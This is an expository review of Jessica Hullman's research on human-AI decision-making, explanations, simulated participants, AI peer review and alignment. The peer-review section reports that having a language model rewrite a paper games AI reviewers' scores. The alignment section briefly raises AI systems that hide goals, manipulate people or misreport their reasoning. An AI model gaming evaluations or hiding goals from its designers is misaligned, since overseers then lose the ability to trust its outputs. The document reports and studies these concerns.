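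In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (ICLR 2026), Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure how much an AI's prediction adds to the information in people's unaided decisions. They calculate the score an ideal agent would get with those decisions as its only signal, then with the AI's prediction as well. The difference is the AI's complementary information value. The calculation assumes that any information people use eventually affects their decisions.

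They tested the measure on 421 people, who each guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two, the year of remodeling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six facts, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could interpret. Both were off by about 14% on average, but the first offered more than twice as much complementary information. In theory, it could cut people's error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the second.

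Some participants also saw SHAP values, a common type of explanation that shows how far each fact moved the prediction up or down. Others saw SHAP values with highlights on the facts that gave the AI information missing from people's own guesses. The researchers identified these facts using unaided guesses they had collected from other people beforehand. With the first AI and no explanation, people's error was 6.0 percentage points lower than in their unaided guesses. SHAP values alone made no visible difference, with a reduction of 5.9 points, while adding the highlights brought the reduction to 6.9 points.

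The comparison between the two AIs is less convincing. Across all explanation conditions, the first reduced error by 6.2 points and the second by 6.0, and the uncertainty intervals overlap. With highlights, the second AI's reduction was only 5.3 points. If the three groups counted equally, the second AI's other two groups must have averaged about 6.3, more than the first AI managed without highlights. The first AI, which had more information to add, was apparently more helpful only when the display highlighted that information. This is consistent with the theory, because the value of information is what people could gain, not what they will gain, but it is a reason not to choose an AI by this measure alone. Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, since they built the complementary information into it. Improving on one's own unaided guesses also doesn't establish complementarity,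 which would require beating the AI too.

The measure seems more useful for diagnosis. Guo and colleagues applied it to a data set in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total information value, and people's own decisions contained about 15%. Decisions that people made with the AI's help contained only about 30%, so people left more than half of the AI's information unused. Taking account of flickering faces would have improved people's decisions more than the AI's. Radiologists' reports on chest X-rays contained information that five AI models lacked, and vice versa.

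### What an explanation is worth

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025; published at ICML in 2026) starts with a proof that an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation, because software computes the explanation from the case and the AI's prediction, and the agent already has both. Expecting explanations to help therefore means assuming that people don't extract everything from the case in front of them. That assumption is usually safe, but it means that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model and still be useless to the person reading it.

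Guo and colleagues propose that researchers estimate three values in turn:

- The theoretic value is the ideal agent's score with the details of each case, minus the score with only the prior. If it is small, no explanation can help much.
- The human-complementary value is the ideal agent's score with those details, minus the agent's score with only people's unaided decisions. It shows how much is left to gain after accounting for what people already use.
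- The behavioral value is the difference in people's actual scores with and without the explanation, measured in a randomized experiment.

They went back to the hotel review data, where people had been poor at spotting fakes. Highlighting words that mattered to the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, so most of the gain from highlighting didn't depend on which words were chosen. In a second study, on whether product reviews were positive or negative, the effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. People's own judgments already contained nearly all the useful information in most of those explanations. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure. That is plausible, but they applied it after the results were known, which is weaker evidence than a prediction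 made in advance.

Their last example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The task was to tell whether a small text model had learned from toxic comments, using one to five features of its internal activity. An ideal agent gained little after the third feature. The experiment used a language model, Qwen3-14B, as the judge in place of human participants. This judge gained nothing from one or two features, 2 percentage points of accuracy from three, and 4 from five, so with three features it was still missing information they contained. The example shows how to do the calculation, but it is not evidence about how well human auditors would do.

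Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the AI's recommendation. Guo and colleagues disagree, because a notice that the AI is often unreliable doesn't help people verify its recommendation in the case at hand, yet may prompt them to use what they know. This is a fair counterexample to a strict rule, but it doesn't contradict Fok and Weld's observation that explanations rarely produce complementarity. In a 2024 meta-analysis consistent with that observation, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that explanations made no significant difference.

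### Objections and replies

Outside the laboratory, doctors and managers aren't told the prior or the scoring rule. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show how much missing information matters even for a perfectly rational person. If that person knows how the AI's predictions relate to the truth, any new information in them is useful. Otherwise, the person needs a rule for using the AI that won't backfire, whatever the AI's true quality. Such a rule exists if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors don't tend to coincide with the person's. In the simplest version of their model, the covariance of the two sets of errors can be positive, but it must be less than the AI's minimum covariance with the truth multiplied by the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error. This limit is lower for experts because error makes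 up a smaller share of the variation in their estimates.

Byun and Wilder then compared people with language models on forecasting and social science questions, and found that people's and models' errors did tend to coincide. Prompting the models to look for factors that others had missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it.

This supports the rule that experimenters should tell participants how good the AI is. But it also suggests that anyone working with a new system can be unable to meet the rational benchmark, which assumes that knowledge. The explanations paper partly addresses cases where nobody agrees on the scores. For two-state problems, Guo and colleagues test signals under a set of scoring rules, each with a different probability at which a person should switch actions. If one signal does better than another under all of these rules, it does better under any scoring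 rule. If the ranking changes from one rule to another, somebody still has to decide which errors matter most. The method always needs cases with known outcomes.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline raise several objections themselves, including that some researchers leave the goal of a task vague on purpose, hoping participants will bring their real motives. Hullman and colleagues reply that people in an experiment don't have the motives they would have in life, so the resulting variation may only reflect confusion. They imagine a study in which participants see an election forecast, decide whether to vote, and win money if their candidate wins a simulated election that ignores their vote. The study's researchers favor the chart that makes people vote more in close races. But voting costs nothing and doesn't affect the payment, so neither choice is better. If the researchers added a cost for voting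 and explained the rules, a sensible participant would never vote. A fully specified experiment can thus be clear but no longer address the behavior it was meant to study. Hullman and colleagues concede that applying any laboratory result to the world "will always be a leap of faith".

Hullman and her coauthors reply to people who reject expected utility as a standard that a researcher may use another one but has to justify it with equal rigor. That is reasonable for a researcher who wants to call people biased, but it is a weaker answer to someone who doubts that the decision has a single right standard.

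The objection that people have limited attention is harder to dismiss, because the ideal agent in these calculations reads everything without using any time or effort. Wu and colleagues remark that a rational viewer would watch a hypothetical outcome plot forever. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, the 2024 forerunner of the complementary information paper, lists as a limitation that its values describe what an ideal decision maker could gain. Hullman and her co-authors answer that the benchmark is a standard for comparison, not a prediction of how people behave. But a busy radiologist who captures 40% of the available gain may be making excellent use of limited time or may be careless, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

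Researchers still disagree about what good reliance is. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views. They agree with Hullman's group that people's reported trust is a poor guide to whether they use advice well. But they hold that people who accept everything a very accurate AI recommends are merely complying, even if their results improve. In the inspector example, though, an ideal agent would accept everything. Raees and Papangelis value the ability to tell good advice from bad, which an inspector would need if the AI got worse, while the benchmark measures only the expected score on the problem as specified.

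Trust and experience may also matter for their own sake. Hullman, Kale and Hartline set aside the seven studies of perceptions and taste because those studies had no correct answer to score responses against. They don't claim that such research is worthless. A hospital could reasonably want to know whether its staff resent a system that improves their decisions, and it would have to ask them to find out.

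## Views on AI in science, peer review and alignment

In her writing about science, Hullman often complains that researchers treat a result as evidence for more than it can support. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) made this criticism of two fields in *The Worst of Both Worlds*, which compares psychology, where many well-known findings had failed to replicate, with machine learning, where researchers had begun to worry about the same problem.

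Psychologists and machine learning researchers make many of the same mistakes, even though psychologists usually run experiments to explain behavior and machine learning researchers build models to predict things. In both fields, researchers imply that a result will hold beyond the people or data they studied, and they leave out choices that affected it. A psychologist may measure several outcomes in a small sample and report the one that reached statistical significance. A machine learning researcher may train a model many times with different settings, report the best run, and compare it with a rival method that was tuned much less. Readers can't tell how much either result would have changed under other reasonable choices. The claims are also hard to refute, because the original researchers can blame a failed replication on some difference in setup.

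Machine learning researchers had an extra reason for confidence, since they test their models on data they keep out of training. But the test means little if information from those data leaked into training, or if the model will be used on different data. Hullman and colleagues argued that researchers still need to think about how their data arose, even when the data sets are large and the predictions accurate.

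The title refers to the danger that each field will borrow the other's methods without learning their limits. Hullman and colleagues thought careful borrowing could help both fields. Machine learning researchers could learn from psychologists' efforts to work out why findings fail to replicate, and could use explanatory methods to find out what a model has learned. Psychologists could use prediction to check whether they have fitted an explanation to noise. Hullman was also one of 19 researchers who wrote REFORMS (2024), a checklist of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning.

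### Simulated participants

Social scientists can now ask a language model how someone of a given age, sex and education would respond, instead of recruiting people. Simulating participants this way is cheap and almost instant. Advocates hope to use it to study groups that are hard to reach, ask more questions than people would tolerate, and even estimate past opinions.

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) review some impressive early results from simulating people, but argue that these don't justify replacing human subjects with simulations. Cui and colleagues simulated 156 experiments in psychology and management, and reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people and built a simulation of each one. The simulations predicted people's answers to the General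 Social Survey 85% as accurately as the same people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Researchers who rely on such results use what Hullman and colleagues call heuristic validation. These researchers show that simulated and human answers match in one study, then use simulated answers alone in a related one. Hullman and colleagues accept this for many exploratory tasks but not for confirming a hypothesis. The original study may have been in the model's training data, in which case a good match is weak evidence that the model will match people in new studies. Of 53 papers in an earlier review, only one compared models with people on new scenarios.

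Even a model that is accurate on average can produce biased estimates. Suppose younger people give $20 to a charity on average and older people give $24. A model that guesses $2 too low for the young and $2 too high for the old has an average error of zero if the groups are the same size, but it doubles the difference between them from $4 to $8. In a simple regression, the bias in the estimated difference is Cov(Z, ε)/Var(Z), where Z marks the group and ε is the model's error. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a model labeled 90% of items correctly, but estimates that used its labels were biased by roughly 30%, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out such bias, a researcher would have to know how the model's errors relate to every variable in the analysis, which requires the human data that the model was supposed to replace.

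For confirmatory work, Hullman and colleagues favor statistical calibration. The researcher collects answers from some real people, has the model predict the answers of those people and of a much larger simulated group, and uses the human data to correct for the model's errors. One version, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average this way:

estimate = human average − λ × (model's average for the same people − model's average for the large group)

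Suppose 200 people give $22 on average. The model predicts an average of $27 for them and $26 for 10,000 simulated people from the same population. These predictions are about $5 too high, but the error cancels out because the formula uses only the difference between them. The $1 difference suggests that the 200 people happened to be slightly more generous than the population, so with λ set to 1 the estimate falls to $21. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and sets it near zero if the predictions are useless.

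Calibration lets a researcher draw the usual statistical conclusions about people, provided both groups represent the same population and the human sample is large enough. But so far it hasn't much reduced the amount of human data needed. When Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated moral decisions to 10,000 human ones, they got the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. Hullman and colleagues admit that a researcher with enough human data to correct the model may be just as happy to use those data alone.

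Researchers can also use simulations to choose which studies to run with people. This is less risky because the conclusion still comes from human data, but it may not save effort. Cui and colleagues' models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If one model had both that rate and the 81% rate, a significant simulated result would not help distinguish effects that appeared in people from those that didn't. Ranking effects by their simulated size might still help, since larger simulated effects tended to go with larger human ones. Hullman and colleagues suggest that labs publish their simulated results alongside the human ones, so that others can learn how far to trust the rankings.

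Hullman's own work on decisions suggests a defense of less rigorous simulation, because a biased signal can still be useful. A company choosing among twenty advertisements can work with biased estimates if they help it choose better than it would have without the simulation, and if they cost less than a survey. Heuristic validation could be enough for that purpose if the rankings held up on new advertisements, but a paper that claims to have measured a human behavior needs stronger validation.

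The evidence that models can simulate particular individuals has since weakened. In autumn 2026 Hullman discussed two new tests in *Digital twins version 2.0*. Pew Research gave a model detailed survey answers from real people and had it predict their answers to about 300 later questions. The predicted share choosing each answer was off by 12 percentage points on average. In 19 new studies, Peng and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.2 between people's responses and those of their simulated twins, compared with 0.15 when the model had only demographic facts. Earlier studies reported higher correlations partly because they compared answers across questions. A model can do well on that measure by predicting which statements most people agree with, even if it can't tell one person from another.

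Hullman does not dismiss the method, because models are improving and prompting may not be the best way to extract the information they contain. But she doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) could predict most individual opinions and actions.

### What automated checks can establish

AI has also made papers much faster to write, and many conferences no longer have enough reviewers to read them carefully. As reviews become less reliable, authors have more reason to submit weak papers and hope to get lucky. Many researchers want AI to do some of the checking.

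In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) examined 23 papers that link machine-detectable signals to research quality. She separates integrity filtering, which checks that a paper is what it claims to be, from epistemic filtering, which uses such signals to judge its scientific worth. Integrity checks look for plagiarism, fake citations and code that doesn't produce the reported numbers. Epistemic signals include whether a result replicates on new data and whether the researchers preregistered their analysis by filing a plan before collecting data. Hullman thinks current AI is well suited to integrity checks. She criticizes authors who show that AI can detect an epistemic signal and then write as if they had shown that the signal identifies good science.

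Replication can't guarantee that a claim is true, because the same mistake can produce the same result twice. If test data leaked into a model's training, the model may outperform other models every time someone reruns the comparison. A real improvement may also fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small to detect it reliably. The definition of a successful replication is partly arbitrary too, since a large enough sample can make a tiny effect statistically significant.

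Preregistration helps readers interpret reported error rates by showing which analyses the researchers planned. But an analysis conceived after seeing the data can be valid if the statistics account for this. Hullman also worries that requiring preregistration would penalize exploratory work, which has driven much of the progress in machine learning. She has similar doubts about multiverse analysis, in which researchers run many reasonable versions of the same analysis. If 80% of the versions agree, that doesn't mean the result has an 80% chance of being true, because the researchers chose which versions to include.

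Hullman proposes that developers of review tools state their assumptions: what a signal is supposed to reveal, which decision it should inform, when it will mislead, how reviewers may misread it and how authors will adapt. Developers who want to make a stronger case should calculate the signal's value in a fully specified decision problem, as she does for AI advice.

Her own example uses a statistical model fitted to 100 psychology replications. A reviewer has to decide whether to flag a study, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The reviewer might want to know whether the true effect is strong relative to the noise (at least 2.8 times the standard error, which gives a study an 80% chance of a significant result) or whether the reported effect goes in the right direction. The table shows how often an ideal reviewer would decide correctly.

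| Information available | Is the effect strong enough? | Is the direction right? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 78.3% |
| Statistical significance | 84.3% | 78.3% |
| Result of an exact replication | 86.2% | 78.3% |
| Both | 92.5% | 78.3% |

Both checks help with strength but not with direction, which supports Hullman's argument that a check has value only for a particular decision. But the result for direction depends on her assumption that passing a wrong result is as bad as flagging a right one. Under that assumption, an ideal reviewer flags a study only if its direction is more likely wrong than right, and in this model even disappointing results on both checks don't make it so. If passing a wrong result were much worse, the same checks could help with direction too.

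### The dispute over AI reviewers

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue against using today's AI systems to write reviews. They compared human and AI-generated reviews from the ICLR 2026 conference and found that AI reviewers agreed with each other too much, so relying on them would narrow the range of views in reviews. Having a language model rewrite a paper could also significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. They want a moratorium until AI reviewers can preserve diversity of views and resist gaming.

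Hullman agrees that AI review needs more rigorous evidence, but thinks a reviewer nobody can game is the wrong goal. Scientific quality doesn't reduce to a fixed set of signals, so authors will do more of whatever a reviewer rewards and neglect the rest. In a blog post about the paper, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, she writes that the relevant question is which assumptions and incentives researchers are willing to tolerate.

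She is right that no reviewer can fully resist gaming, and authors game human reviewers too. But this doesn't fully answer the rewriting experiment. Having a model rewrite a paper takes little effort and needn't improve the research, whereas an author who adds robustness checks to please a reviewer has to do work that might expose a problem. A conference can still reasonably reject a reviewer that rewards a quick rewrite.

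The disagreement is partly about degree, and experiments could narrow it. Researchers could test whether AI is easier to fool than human reviewers by showing the original and rewritten papers to humans too. A conference could study how authors adapt by announcing AI checks for some randomly chosen subject areas and waiting a few years. The results would support the view of Baumann and colleagues if papers in those areas passed more checks but contained as many errors as before, and Hullman's view if errors fell despite some gaming.

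Hullman became more critical of reviewers in November 2026, after authors received their ICLR 2027 reviews. About half of the reviews of her own submissions scored above 50% on Pangram, an AI-text detector. The conference had allowed reviewers limited use of AI if they disclosed it, a policy she considered hopeless. In *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, she argues that authors can already get AI feedback themselves, so a reviewer who only passes on more of it adds nothing.

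Hullman would have the conference run validated AI tools centrally to reproduce key results, verify proofs and look for data leakage. Some failures could justify rejecting a paper without review. Reviewers would see any contestable findings and concentrate on significance and novelty. They could still use a language model to ask questions about a paper, but the conference would supply it so that organizers could trace where reviewers' claims came from.

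This mostly extends the June paper. Hullman still separates checks that can settle a question from signals that need judgment, and now says who should run them. She also opposes letting reviewers use AI as they please, a change of emphasis from June, when she was mainly concerned with how developers justify their tools. That opposition brings her close to Baumann and colleagues on AI-written reviews, though she still disagrees with them about automated checks.

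One November proposal fits less well with the June paper. Hullman wants conferences to start rejecting papers without review if Pangram flags them as mostly AI-written, which would use who wrote the text as a proxy for the quality of the research. She had examined the assumptions behind a similar rule in an earlier post, *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*. Suppose 40% of authors do their own thinking and much of their own writing, 40% leave most of the thinking and writing to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but let AI write them up. A flagged paper then has about a two-thirds chance of coming from someone who left the thinking to AI. If wrongly rejecting a paper is twice as bad as wrongly passing one, that is the break-even point. If the 20% is instead 25%, the chance falls to 62%, and the conference shouldn't reject on the flag alone. Hullman acknowledged that she didn't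 know the real proportions, and the November post doesn't give a better estimate.

Detectors can also misidentify who wrote a text. This is rare for text that people write unaided (roughly 1 in 10,000 documents, according to Pangram's own audits). But *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* reports that five leading detectors all misclassified some reviews that people had written and AI had only polished. A conference that allows polishing therefore risks accusing honest reviewers, which is a practical argument for Hullman's plan to keep AI use under the organizers' control.

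### Alignment and AI minds

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human values and preferences. In *Who understands alignment anyway* (May 2024), Hullman responded to a complaint from human-computer interaction researchers that machine learning researchers were reinventing their field under a new name. She thought they had a point. Companies often train chatbots on the choices of annotators who follow loose criteria such as "most helpful", whereas user-centered designers start by asking what different groups of people want. She compared these designers to a consulting statistician who is asked for a better technique and replies that the client needs different data.

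But she also thought machine learning researchers could solve many of the narrower problems themselves, such as how to collect annotators' preferences, and had little incentive to slow down for a difficult collaboration. She advised critics who wanted influence to learn machine learning first.

A commenter objected that the hardest problems are technical, since a powerful system might have a hidden goal and manipulate people to achieve it, which a better interface wouldn't fix. Hullman replied that she didn't expect her field to solve many of the specific problems that machine learning researchers call alignment. She thought it could contribute by paying attention to people's needs and values at every stage of design. Her claim is modest and plausible, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a system could still hide a goal from designers who paid that attention.

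In autumn 2026 Hullman applied the idea of alignment to research itself in *Science is not naturally aligned*, a reply to people who expect science to progress faster once AI can do it without humans. Drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, she argues that scientists work out what counts as objective by criticizing one another, which requires people who can answer for a result. She accepts that computer verification is a reason to believe an AI-generated result, but she fears that people who can no longer follow or challenge such results will eventually lose the ability to judge AI's work at all. She doesn't think this has happened yet. Her prediction could turn out wrong if people learn from AI's results as students learn from textbooks.

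Hullman has also written several times about whether words like "belief" and "reasoning" suit AI. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (January 2026), a dialogue she says she more or less overheard, an audience member objects to a speaker's talk of language models' "beliefs". The speaker answers that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either. In a post that spring, Hullman partly agreed, saying she could see no non-arbitrary line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that are just convenient to describe that way. She also saw some merit in the computer scientist John McCarthy's view that mental terms are useful when they help people predict what a machine will do.

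She worried that people forget they are using a shorthand. A suicidal person, for instance, may be worse off for assuming that a chatbot understands their situation. She suggested terms such as "fake thinking trace" for the text a model produces before its answer.

In *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, Hullman (2026) criticizes the argument that it is unfair to expect AI to report its reasoning more accurately than people, who often misreport their own. She calls this "bad logic" because two kinds of report can both be unreliable and still come from very different processes. She adds that words like "reasoning" get their meaning from inner experience, since people can feel the difference between really thinking and going through the motions.

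The logical point is sound, but it shows only that the comparison with people doesn't justify the words, not that the words are wrong. The appeal to experience is weaker because it gives no way to tell whether anything else has such experience. The paper on simulated participants has a more practical answer: researchers have spent years learning why people misreport and how to detect it, and would have to develop different methods for models. Hullman and colleagues also point out that models have an advantage, since researchers can examine their internal workings directly instead of relying on what they report.

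Hullman does not appear to have stated a view on catastrophic risk from AI. In her 2024 post, she mentions catastrophe only as one of the dangers alignment is meant to avoid, and in her blog posts from February to December 2026 she neither estimates its likelihood nor takes a position on AI legislation. In *What stories should we tell about science now?*, she writes that some of Silicon Valley's beliefs about AGI "border on religious". She also asks whether a misaligned AI that pursued its own goals in the background would count as scientific progress. She wants institutions independent of AI companies to help society judge what the technology has achieved, but her detailed proposals are for conferences and journals.
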